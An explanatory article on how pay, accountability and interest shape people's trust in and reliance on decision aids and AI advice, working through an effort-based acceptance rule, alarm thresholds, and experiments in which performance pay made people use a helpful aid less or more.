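# How Pay and Evaluation Affect Users' Trust in Automated Systems

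## What does a trust study measure, and what motivates its participants?

Research on trust in automation examines how people come to depend on machines that can be wrong, such as autopilots, alarms, credit-scoring programs and, more recently, AI models that give advice. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person makes a series of decisions with a decision aid. A decision aid is any rule, alarm, algorithm or AI model that gives advice while leaving the final decision to the person. Researchers usually pay participants, and some also pay extra for good answers or tell participants that someone will judge their work. These incentives could change how people rate a machine or how often they use its advice. They therefore affect how far an experiment's results apply to a pilot, a doctor or anyone else who has their own reasons to get things right.

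In one typical experiment, participants planned trips with advice from an AI system and earned a bonus of £0.20 for each accurate answer, according to *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing payment for such studies. Suppose a participant has 20 trips to plan, with two possible routes for each. She looks at the routes, sees which one the system recommends, and picks one. At the end, she receives her basic fee plus up to £4 in bonuses and fills in a questionnaire about how much she trusted the system.

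In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers and found 46 studies in which participants saw a recommendation and chose whether to follow it. In another 14, participants gave their own answer first, so researchers could see whether the advice changed it. Both designs give researchers a record of choices and a set of ratings, which are different measures but are easily both called "trust".

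### Why trust requires something to lose

Researchers on AI advice most often quote the definition of trust in *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as an attitude in which the user expects that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. An older definition, from management research, appears in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). It describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were writing about people, such as a supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account, and later authors applied the idea to machines.

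A willingness is slightly different from an attitude because it is closer to action, but both definitions include vulnerability. To show why vulnerability matters, Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee who cooperates with a coworker he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any betrayal. This would look like trust to an observer, but the employee cooperates because the manager's threat protects him.

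Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to AI. In their example, a loan officer uses a program's credit scores, and if a score is wrong, the applicant may default. The question of trusting the program arises only if the officer believes that a default is possible and would be bad for her. They conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor the model's trustworthiness. Vereschak and colleagues suggest using the word "confidence" instead of "trust" when there is no vulnerability. A patient with a mild illness who takes a harmless treatment has confidence in the doctor's suggestion, whereas accepting a treatment that could have serious side effects involves trust.

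Without her bonus, the trip planner earns the same fee whether her answers are right or wrong. Nobody will travel the routes, either. If she accepts every recommendation the system makes, she may trust it, or she may want to finish early.

She could still trust the system without a stake, and sincerely believe that she would use it for her own holiday. Mayer and colleagues point out that a person risks nothing by holding a trusting attitude, and takes a risk only by acting on it. But without a stake, it is harder to infer her trust from her behaviour. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person acts when their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. To use made-up numbers, if the perceived risk is 0, a user with a trust level of 1 and a user with a trust level of 9 will both follow the advice, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from their choices about the difference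 between them. If the risk rises to 5, only the second user will follow it, and the difference becomes visible.

### The same rating, different behaviour

Lee and See separate trust from reliance, which is what the user does, such as following the machine's output, accepting it or delegating to it. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. The process also depends on the user's workload, their confidence in their own skill, the risk they perceive and the effort of switching the machine on.

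Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, each plan the 20 trips. The system recommends the better route on 16 trips and the worse one on 4. Each trip has only two routes, so a participant who rejects wrong advice always picks the better one.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Right advice followed | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Wrong advice followed | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
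| All advice followed | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Correct final answers | 17 | 14 |
| Bonus earned | £3.40 | £2.80 |

A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would report that Ana and Ben trust the system equally. Looking only at their choices, the researcher would report a large difference in "trust", when the real difference might be that Ben thinks he is good at reading maps. The overall rate of following advice also doesn't show that Ben was better at catching bad advice but still did worse than Ana. He would have earned £3.20 if he had always followed the system's advice.

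The two kinds of data have different weaknesses. Ratings depend on the question and on what people are able and willing to report about themselves. Some questionnaires have a single item. In one study, for example, researchers asked participants how much they had trusted an algorithm's predictions about speed daters. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) paid participants $4.50 for about 14 minutes. Those who rated an AI assistant answered three items, on how trustworthy it seemed, how comfortable they felt relying on it and whether they trusted its information. In their review, Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different questionnaires among the 32 papers that used one with several questions. This variety makes it hard to compare ratings across studies.

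Behaviour is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but researchers can more easily misread it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, advises researchers not to equate a programmer's acceptance of an assistant's output with trust. A programmer might accept a block of suggested code because correcting it is quicker than typing it from scratch. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, calls the questionnaire answer "perceived trust" and the choice to depend on a machine "demonstrated trust", and recommends collecting both. He adds that reliance without risk does not require trust, so a choice demonstrates trust only if the participant knows they could lose something by it.

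Definitions of trust differ. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, when people are vulnerable and have limited control. He acknowledges that acceptance, delegation and similar behaviours are proxies, which have to be interpreted in light of the incentives and information in each experiment. This is a reasonable choice for an economist, but it means that an "effect on trust" can be a change in ratings in one paper and a change in clicks in another.

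### Relying too much, too little, or without looking

Ana followed wrong advice three times, which is over-reliance. A driver over-relies when she follows her navigation app down a road that she knows is jammed every evening. Ben rejected right advice five times, which is under-reliance. A traveller under-relies when he ignores an app's correct warning that his train is cancelled and waits on the platform for an hour. Lee and See call these errors "misuse" and "disuse", and describe more serious cases. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

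Over-reliance can be measured against different standards. A simple measure counts the cases in which someone followed wrong advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) instead describes over-reliance as accepting AI advice when the person's own judgement would have given a better result. The two measures can give different results. Suppose that Ana, working alone, would have chosen correctly on only 12 of the 20 trips, and would have chosen the worse route on one of the trips where the system was wrong. The simple count would include that trip as over-reliance, but by the second standard the advice left her no worse off, and her general habit of following the system was sensible. Irlenbusch also considers what the user could have known, defining over-reliance as following a system *despite* evidence that it is unreliable. A participant who has had no chance to learn about a system's errors will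 find it hard to avoid them.

A related term, automation bias, refers to how the person reached the decision. It means using a decision aid's output in place of one's own search for information. It can lead to two kinds of mistake:

- An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. You send a letter containing "form" where you meant "from", because the spelling checker did not underline it and you did not reread the page.
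- A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid despite available evidence against it. You turn into a one-way street because the navigation app said "turn left", although there is a no-entry sign at the corner.

The trip-planning task can produce only commission errors, since the system makes a recommendation on every trip. To observe omission errors, a researcher needs an aid that can fail to signal a problem, such as an alarm on a simulated flight deck, and a participant who could have noticed the problem by other means. Final answers are also weak evidence of automation bias, because someone can compare both routes carefully and still agree with a wrong recommendation. To find out whether participants skipped that comparison, the researcher has to record what they looked at before they decided.

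### Three reasons to do well

Participants may try hard for several reasons, and the experiments on motivation mostly deal with three of them.

An external incentive is a reward or penalty that the researcher attaches to the task. In these studies it is usually money, either a bonus for each correct answer, as in trip planning, or a deduction for each wrong one. A few researchers have used other penalties, such as making participants wait several seconds after an error. Many more use imaginary losses, such as game points or a simulated crash, and real stakes are comparatively rare, according to surveys of the field.

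Miller argues that the possibility of failing to earn a 20-pence bonus creates enough risk for the experiment to measure trust. He concedes that losing a small bonus cannot compare with the risk of an invasive medical treatment, but points to evidence that small sums affect people's choices in economic games. He also warns against treating such results as evidence about high-stakes decisions. His view seems about right, although it leaves open how much trust a 20-pence risk can reveal.

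User evaluation is the participant's knowledge or belief that someone will assess their performance or decisions. The form researchers have tested most often is accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone. To create this expectation, an experimenter might tell participants that they will be interviewed about their decisions after the task, or that a camera is recording the session. Participants have to be told before the task, because a surprise interview cannot affect decisions they have already made. Their belief matters more than whether the interview happens, so an experimenter could announce one and never hold it. Miller lists deception as one way to create a sense of risk, and notes that it raises clear ethical concerns.

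Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is interesting or matters to the person, apart from any reward or judgement. Experimenters can't assign it, so they usually choose participants or a task for which the interest already exists. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) studied people who already used an app that identifies birds from photographs. The researchers asked whether anyone is vulnerable when identifying a bird. They noted that there are around 10,000 species, some of which look very much alike, and concluded that users did have something at stake, though some had much more than others. But people who care about birds also tend to know about them, so if they treat the app's answers differently from the way other people do, the cause could be their interest or their expertise. Researchers can avoid this problem with a cash bonus because they can assign it at random.

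In practice the three motives overlap. Participants offered a bonus for accuracy can infer that a person or a program is scoring their answers. Miller set up one of his own experiments as a game. Afterward, some participants made a leaderboard, and people began asking to take part again without pay so they could climb it. They may have enjoyed the game, wanted others to see their names, or both. *When Thinking Pays Off* also cites earlier work in which intrinsic motivation interacts with outside incentives, so a researcher who pays keen birdwatchers for correct answers can't assume that the money simply adds to their interest.

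A bonus that helps researchers measure trust may also change how much participants rely on the machine. Researchers may add one so that participants have something to lose, and so that following the advice can count as trust. But the bonus also gives participants a reason to work harder, check the advice, or leave the decision to whichever they think is more accurate, themselves or the machine. *Incentive-Tuning* lists several purposes for the £0.20 trip-planning bonus, including fair pay, accurate decisions and a closer resemblance to real life.

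## Why would pay change how much someone relies on a machine?

The simplest explanation is that checking a machine's advice takes work, and a bonus changes how much work is worth doing. The trip planner has to compare two options to pick a route herself, but she can accept the system's recommendation with one click. Whether the comparison is worth the effort depends on how much more accurate she is than the system and how much she earns by being right.

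In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula. They wanted to train AI models that work well with people, so they needed to predict when a user would accept a recommendation. *When Thinking Pays Off* extends the formula to rewards of any size and uses it to explain over-reliance.

### The acceptance rule

In the model, the user either accepts the recommendation unchanged or ignores it and solves the problem alone. She earns a reward γ if the final answer is right and loses a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving the problem herself also costs her λ, the monetary value of her time and mental effort, whether or not she gets it right.

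| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | γ | −β |
| Solve it alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right, and P_H the chance that she would be right alone. Her average earnings from each option are:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

Solve: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

A user who wants to earn as much as possible accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β cancels, and dividing both sides by (γ + β) gives the rule:

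P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If working out an answer took no effort, a user would accept the AI's answer whenever the AI was at least as accurate as she was. Because it does take effort, she also accepts answers from an AI that is less accurate than she is, and she accepts a larger gap in accuracy when little money depends on the answer.

Suppose she would be right 80% of the time alone, avoiding the effort is worth 1p to her, and there is no penalty. With a reward of 6p, her threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.80 − 1/6, or about 0.63. With a reward of 60p, it rises to about 0.78. An AI that is right 70% of the time falls between these thresholds. For 6p, accepting its answer earns her 4.2p on average, while solving the problem herself is worth 3.8p after subtracting the effort, so she accepts. For 60p, accepting earns 42p and solving is worth 47p after effort, so she works alone.

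In both cases she believes the AI is right 70% of the time, and she would say so if a researcher asked, but she would go from accepting everything to accepting nothing. A change in reliance after a change in pay is therefore weak evidence that trust has changed.

At 6p she follows a system that is less accurate than she is, even though she knows exactly how accurate both of them are. This counts as over-reliance if the standard is what her own judgement would have achieved. The main argument of *When Thinking Pays Off* is that over-reliance can come from the payment scheme even when the user is rational and fully informed, so better explanations or training may not remove it. The paper names medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as areas of concern, because large caseloads make effort more burdensome there and pay may not reflect the value of an independent opinion.

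It is less clear that the user is making a mistake. She gives up 0.6p in expected reward to save effort she values at a penny. That is a good deal for her, but it may be a bad one for a traveller who misses a connection as a result. According to the paper, workers in low-stakes settings may reasonably prefer to save effort even if it makes them slightly less accurate.

Under this rule, rewards and penalties are interchangeable, so a 6p reward produces the same threshold as a 3p reward with a 3p penalty. A bigger bonus raises the threshold only if the cost of effort doesn't grow with it. If the main cost of solving one problem is losing time for others that pay the same bonus, multiplying the bonus by ten also multiplies λ by ten, and the threshold doesn't change. Participants in the paper's experiment faced this kind of cost because they had five minutes for 30 images.

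Bansal and colleagues also assume that accepting is the easier option. That fits a recommendation on a screen, but an operator may have to set up an automatic controller before using it. Suppose she is right 80% of the time by hand, and values the extra effort of setting up the controller, compared with doing the job herself, at a penny. The threshold is now above 0.80, but it falls from about 0.97 at a reward of 6p to 0.82 at 60p, so higher pay makes her more willing to use the machine.

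### Paying for independent work

If effort lowers the threshold, an employer could pay for the effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* adds a bonus θ, which the user receives only if she solves the problem alone and gets it right. Her average earnings from solving rise by P_H × θ, and the rule becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The fraction is zero when the bonus, θ, equals λ/P_H. In the example, that is £0.01/0.80, or 1.25p. She collects the bonus 80% of the time, so it is worth a penny on average, which offsets her effort. She then accepts advice only from a system at least as accurate as she is, whatever the basic reward.

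A bonus that is too large creates the opposite problem. With a 3p reward and a 3p bonus, her threshold would be about 1.27. Since no probability can exceed 1, she would refuse advice even from a system that was never wrong. An employer may set the bonus too high by mistake, because λ and P_H are hard to observe and vary between people and between tasks. In the paper's experiment, bonuses for independent work reduced acceptance of AI advice, including on images where the AI did better than people.

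### The rule for alarms

An alarm poses a slightly different problem, because the user can be wrong in two ways that may have very different costs. She can act on a false alarm, at a cost of c_false, or ignore a real fault, at a cost of c_miss. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the general calculation, which compares the average result of acting with that of not acting. If correct decisions cost nothing and p is the chance that the fault is real, acting costs (1 − p) × c_false on average and ignoring the alarm costs p × c_miss. She should act when:

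p > c_false/(c_false + c_miss)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed fault costs 4, the threshold is 0.2. If the costs are swapped, it is 0.8. If an alarm is right half the time, she should therefore always respond under the first set of costs and never under the second, even though her belief about the alarm is the same. Switching from the first to the second would save her many wasted trips, but she would no longer fix any of the faults it reports.

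Raising both costs tenfold leaves this threshold unchanged, since only their ratio matters. The acceptance rule does depend on the size of the stakes, because it includes effort, which matters less as the stakes rise. An experimenter who pays more for every correct response therefore has no reason to expect a change in how people respond to alarms, unless checking an alarm takes effort.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. "Compliance" means acting when the alarm sounds, and "reliance", used more narrowly than elsewhere in this field, means taking no precautions while it is silent. In both cases, acting is justified when the probability of a fault exceeds the same threshold, but that probability depends on whether the alarm is sounding. If an unnecessary precaution costs 1 and a missed fault costs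 4, doing nothing while the alarm is silent is justified only if the chance of an unreported fault is below 0.2.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyzes a real case at an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. If the sensor is wrong, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead climb a ladder and look inside, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels. Washing without looking has the lower expected cost only when the probability that the container is empty is above a threshold of 5,040/(5,040 + 750), or about 0.87.

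The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. If an operator thinks the container is full but the alert indicates that it is empty, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8%. Starting the wash then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, against about 750 for checking, so the operator should follow the alert despite his doubts.

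These sums leave out what the operator himself stands to lose. The dairy doesn't fine him for ruining the milk, but the mistake hurts his reputation. When Douer and colleagues described such an accident to five employees, the operator thought following the alert was mostly correct, while the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible for the loss. The finance and quality managers took a similar view to the supervisor's. At these probabilities, an operator who cared only about avoiding blame and avoiding the climb should still follow a doubtful alert, unless the blame seemed more than 400 times as bad as a trip up the ladder. With a less reliable sensor, concern for his reputation could easily change the decision.

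### Do people weigh payoffs this way?

People respond to payoffs, but less than they should under these rules. In the first experiment by Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students decided which products to discard in a simulated factory, using a device that flagged possible faults. They could adjust how readily it raised a flag. They lost 50 points for one kind of error and 120 for the other, and the researchers switched the two penalties between batches. The students adjusted the device in the right direction, but only about a quarter as far as they should have. One group also saw how often a flag, or the absence of one, would be correct at each setting. These students responded well to changes in how common faults were, but still gave too little weight to the penalties.

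The students were choosing a setting for a machine, which is harder than deciding whether to obey it. An earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), measured how people responded to warnings. It also found that people used the warnings less well than they could have, whether or not the warnings were valid.

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) tested the alarm rule with real money. Each of 207 participants started with $25 and would lose $20 if a computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Under the rule, protection is worth buying when the chance of a black ball exceeds 5/20, or 25%. When participants knew this chance, they behaved roughly as the rule predicts: 13% bought protection at a 10% risk and 70% at a 30% risk. But 29% of participants started buying at risks of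 15% or less. This need not be an error, because the rule assumes that people care only about their average earnings, and many people will pay extra to avoid a large loss.

Participants did worse when they had to work out the chance of a black ball from a warning. Some received an all-clear from a source that sometimes raised false alarms but never missed a black ball. That all-clear was certain to be true, yet 28% of them paid for protection, compared with only 5% after an all-clear from a source that was always truthful. The false alarms seem to have made people doubt the all-clears as well. When a warning was certain to be true, around 15% of participants failed to buy protection.

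Participants in this experiment could calculate the probabilities, but the user of an AI system often has only the confidence that the system displays. The acceptance rule depends on this figure being calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose the AI in the earlier example displays 85% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. A user who believes the display will accept its advice at both 6p and 60p, since both thresholds are below 0.85. Raising her pay would not reduce her over-reliance, because she doesn't know there is a reason to work harder.

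### When extra effort pays off

The acceptance rule also treats P_H as a fixed number that the user knows. But pay may change how hard she works once she decides to work alone, and working harder may not make her more accurate. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of payment for performance, mostly in tasks without a machine. The most common result was no effect on average performance, although payment often made performance less variable.

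Payment helped most when attention or persistence could improve the answer. One study tested people's memory of items from accountants' checklists. People who earned 10 cents per correct item, plus a possible prize, recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. The difference was much smaller, 16.3 against 15.8, when they only had to recognise the items in a longer list. In another study, people repeated strings of digits after a small calculation. Higher pay made their pupils widen, a sign of mental effort, but didn't make them more accurate, because they already got 88% right when the pay was low. Other problems are so hard that effort doesn't help people who lack the right training.

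Payment sometimes made people's judgments less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a simple formula for predicting which students had won honours, and told them that it was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it, and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth report the same pattern in a study of bond ratings. They warn that many of the findings that pay hurts performance are open to dispute and need replication.

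The acceptance rule can explain this result if people overestimate their own accuracy. Suppose again that the AI is right 70% of the time, and that the user believes she would be right 80% of the time alone but would actually be right only 60% of the time. At 6p she accepts the advice and gets 70% right. At 60p she decides the problem is worth her full attention, works alone and gets 60% right. The larger bonus makes her less accurate, even though her choice is sensible given what she believes.

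Camerer and Hogarth also noticed that introducing payment changed behaviour more often than increasing it did. The acceptance rule follows a similar pattern. Raising the bonus from 6p to 60p moves the threshold from 0.63 to 0.78, but raising it further to £6 moves the threshold only to about 0.80. People make some effort even without a bonus, although the rule, taken literally, implies they would make none. Volunteers often enjoy the task or want to look clever, and these motives act like a reward on top of any bonus. The more a participant already cares about being right, the less a bonus should change her behaviour.

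Camerer and Hogarth call their review closer to an informed essay than a formal analysis, because they partly relied on studies they happened to know. The review still gives good reason not to assume that a bonus that makes people work harder will also make them more accurate.

### Good advice and bad advice

For a system that gives recommendations, the model predicts that higher pay will make people reject both wrong and right advice more often. The user can judge a recommendation only by the AI's chance of being right, so she treats all recommendations with the same chance the same way. Suppose the AI is calibrated and 70% confident on each of 100 problems, and the user has an 80% chance of solving any of them, including those the AI gets wrong.

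| | Correct at 6p (accepts all) | Correct at 60p (solves all) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (70 problems) | 70 | 56 |
| AI is wrong (30 problems) | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 70 | 80 |

With the larger bonus, she avoids 24 of the AI's mistakes but gets 14 answers wrong that she would have got right by accepting its advice. She gets more answers right overall only because she is in fact more accurate than the AI. If the AI were 90% confident, she would accept its advice at either level of pay, and if it were 50% confident, she would work alone at either level. The larger bonus changes her decision only when the AI's confidence is between 63% and 78%, so an experiment that uses advice outside that range could find no effect of pay.

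A user does better if she can check the advice. Suppose that comparing two routes takes effort she values at a penny and always reveals the better one, so that P_H is 1. She then accepts advice without checking if its probability of being right is above about 0.83 at 6p, or about 0.98 at 60p. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she accepts everything at 6p, including ten wrong recommendations in every hundred. At 60p she checks every recommendation and rejects only the ten wrong ones.

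## Does paying for accuracy make people follow a useful aid more or less?

Experiments have found both effects. In two studies from 1986 and 1990, offering money for accurate predictions made people use a helpful aid less, or reduced the benefit they got from it. In a much larger experiment from 2026, people whose pay depended on accuracy followed an algorithm's advice more closely than people paid a fixed fee did.

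Both results can fit the acceptance rule, since higher pay can make a user rely on a machine less or more, depending on how accurate she thinks she is and whether using the machine takes effort.

### Trying to beat the formula

The older of the two early studies is the honours experiment in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986). Participants made predictions about 20 students with the help of a formula that was right 70% of the time. One group was unpaid, one earned 10 cents for each correct prediction, and one competed for a prize, worth about $7 in 1997 money, for the best performer out of 16. According to Camerer and Hogarth, both paid groups used the formula less and did worse than the unpaid group.

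The size of the drop in accuracy is less clear. The earlier figures of 66% and 63% come from the text of Camerer and Hogarth's review, but their summary table lists 70% without pay, 64% for the 10-cent group and 66% for the group competing for the prize. On either set of figures, the drop was about one prediction in 20 or less. Surprisingly, money didn't help at all, even though people could have got 70% right by following the formula.

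Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found a similar pattern. His participants used three measures of a company's finances to predict which of four ratings its bonds had received. Some also had a decision aid that gave a score for each bond. In the prize condition, the top 2 of 51 participants each won about $121 in 1997 dollars.

| | Average number correct | Variance of scores |
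|---|---|---|
| No aid, no prize | 4.64 | 3.57 |
| No aid, prize | 5.58 | 1.74 |
| Aid, no prize | 6.38 | 1.85 |
| Aid, prize | 6.04 | 3.35 |

The prize raised the average number of bonds rated correctly by almost one for people without the aid, but lowered it slightly for people with the aid. The aid added an average of 1.74 correct ratings for people who weren't competing for the prize but only 0.46 for people who were, about three quarters less.

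The drop from 6.38 to 6.04 is weak evidence on its own. Even with 51 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. The variances are more informative. People who all follow the same aid get similar results. The prize nearly doubled the variance among people who had the aid, which suggests some of them had stopped following it.

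Ashton tested two other kinds of pressure by giving some participants feedback and requiring others to justify their predictions in writing, a form of accountability that later researchers tested in flight simulators. Both raised the average among people without the aid, from 4.64 to 5.55 with feedback and to 5.31 with written justification. The paper's subtitle calls the effects of all three pressures, including money, "paradoxical".

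Camerer and Hogarth's explanation is that paid participants try too hard. A simple formula predicts well with little effort, but money makes people put more effort into their own judgement and then adjust or ignore the formula's answer. This is an interpretation, because Arkes and colleagues didn't measure effort directly. The same thing may happen to experts. Camerer and Hogarth cite a review of nearly a hundred field studies, in areas such as medicine, law and graduate admissions, in which experts predicted less well than simple formulas.

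### A contest is a special case

A prize for the best score gives people another reason to deviate from an aid, even if they know they can't beat it on average. Suppose 16 people each make 20 predictions, and all follow a formula that gets 14 right. They tie, and if the researcher draws lots for the prize, each has about a 6% chance of winning. If one of them reverses a single prediction, she has a 30% chance of scoring 15 and winning outright, and a 70% chance of scoring 13 and losing. Her expected score falls from 14 to 13.6, but her chance of winning the prize is almost five times as high.

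Ashton's paid participants were all in a contest, so some may have gambled in this way without overrating their own ability. Such gambling would produce the larger variance. But it can't fully explain the honours experiment, because people who earned 10 cents per correct prediction gained nothing by standing out from the others, and they did no better than those competing for the prize.

The argument also depends on what rivals do. If most of them ignore a good aid, a participant can get ahead by following it.

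### A larger experiment with the opposite result

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked 1,489 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Their average age was about 25. Participants saw a photo, a description, review scores and a map for each apartment.

About a third of the participants received fixed pay, another third earned more for more accurate estimates, and the rest were in a tournament, where pay depended on how they did compared with others. Within each pay scheme, some people worked without advice, some saw an estimate from an AI model, and others saw advice from a model described as also drawing on five experts in Airbnb pricing. This made nine groups of 142 to 186 people each.

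People who received advice made a first estimate, saw the model's figure and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured reliance as the "weight of advice", how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first says 60, sees advice of 100 and settles on 80, the weight is 0.5.

Greiner and colleagues predicted apartments' true prices by combining the model's advice with the participant's first estimate. The best combination gave the advice a weight of about 0.85 and the estimate a weight of about 0.05, so a participant who simply averaged the two was relying too little on the model.

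The table compares each group's weight of advice with that of people on fixed pay who saw ordinary AI advice.

| | First apartment | Last five apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance pay, AI advice | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Tournament, AI advice | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Fixed pay, AI with experts | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Performance pay, AI with experts | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Tournament, AI with experts | +0.09 | +0.07 |

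With ordinary AI advice, people paid for performance moved about a tenth of the way further towards the model's figure. The tournament had a somewhat smaller effect, which on the first apartment was too small to rule out chance. Competition didn't drive people away from the advice here, although one might have expected them to depart from it to stand out from rivals.

People also worked longer when money depended on the result. With ordinary AI advice, performance pay added about 7 seconds per apartment and the tournament added about 6. The effect fell from 20 seconds or more on the first apartment to about 4 seconds over the last five.

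Participants paid for accuracy spent almost all of their extra time on the first estimate, before they had seen the advice, and less than a second more on the final one. The extra work didn't reliably make their first estimates more accurate. So far this matches the "too much effort" account, in which people respond to money by working harder on their own judgement. But when they saw the model's figure, they moved further towards it than people on fixed pay did.

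It is unclear whether the extra reliance made people more accurate. An earlier summary, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance with and without advice. In a later analysis, the researchers found that incentives had no reliable effect on the error in final estimates among people who had advice. They suspect that large differences between participants, both in their first estimates and in how much they used the advice, hid a small benefit. When they recalculated the results as if everyone in a group had given the advice that group's average weight, performance pay reduced errors, but by less than a tenth as much as the advice itself.

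### Human expertise as a substitute for pay

Describing the model as partly human also increased reliance, mainly among people on fixed pay. On the first apartment, the mention of experts raised the fixed-pay group's weight of advice by 0.09. It made almost no difference among people on performance pay, or in the tournament over the last five apartments.

Money and reassurance may both work by giving people a reason to use the advice. People on fixed pay have little reason to think hard about whether to use it, so a reassuring description can sway them, whereas people paid for accuracy already have a reason to use it. This is a guess, because the experiment recorded what people did and how long they took, but not how they weighed the advice.

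The details of the human involvement seem to have little effect on credibility. In a follow-up survey, Greiner and colleagues gave 1,516 students one of six descriptions of how the experts and the model worked together. In one version the experts made the final prediction after seeing the model's, and in another the model made the final prediction. The average credibility rating was about 6 out of 10 for every version. About a third of the students couldn't correctly recall the description they had read, but the result was the same among those who could.

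In the main experiment, people with performance or tournament pay also said they had used the algorithm more than those on fixed pay. The groups' ratings of its credibility differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The type of pay thus changed reliance much more than trust, and "reliance" replaced "trust" in the paper's title.

### Why did the results differ?

Overconfidence is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In another experiment from the 1986 paper, Arkes and colleagues gave people a baseball quiz and then asked them to pick the Most Valuable Player from three candidates for each of 19 years. Participants knew that they would get about 75% right if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest. Compared with people who did badly on the quiz, those who did well relied less on this rule and made worse choices, but were more confident in their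 performance.

This is only a correlation, and knowledgeable people might ignore a rule for other reasons. They might enjoy using what they know, or feel that an expert shouldn't need a formula. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested the role of overconfidence more directly by trying to reduce it. Their participants judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could look up the prediction of an equation that was right 77% of the time. They rarely looked it up, did worse than the equation and greatly overestimated their own accuracy.

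In the first two experiments, feedback didn't reduce this overconfidence. In the third, Sieck and Arkes gave people more extensive feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Participants became less overconfident, used the equation more and made better judgements. This suggests that they had been ignoring the equation at least partly because they were overconfident, rather than purely out of pride or dislike of formulas.

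So overconfidence helps explain why people neglect good aids. It may not explain the effect of pay, because Sieck and Arkes manipulated feedback and didn't compare levels of payment. In the apartment experiment, which partly tests this, performance pay increased reliance by about 0.08 among overconfident participants and by 0.15 among the rest. The smaller increase among overconfident participants fits the theory, but under its simplest version, pay should have reduced their reliance on the advice.

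In the same experiment, performance pay had a smaller effect on people with more experience of Airbnb, but a larger one on people who felt familiar with the task. Performance pay increased reliance in all of these groups.

How people used the aid may also matter, although this explanation is more speculative. In the honours task, a participant could either follow the formula with almost no work or make the effort to work out her own answer. In the apartment task, everyone had to make their own estimate first, so accepting the advice couldn't save them that work, and the easiest response to the advice was to leave the estimate unchanged. Under the acceptance rule, a bonus should then encourage people to use the advice, just as it encourages an operator to set up an automatic controller that takes effort to start. However, paid participants spent hardly any extra time on their final estimates,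 which counts against this explanation.

Participants in the apartment task could also compromise by moving most of the way from their own estimate to the model's. With a yes-or-no prediction, anyone who disagrees with the formula has to reject its answer completely.

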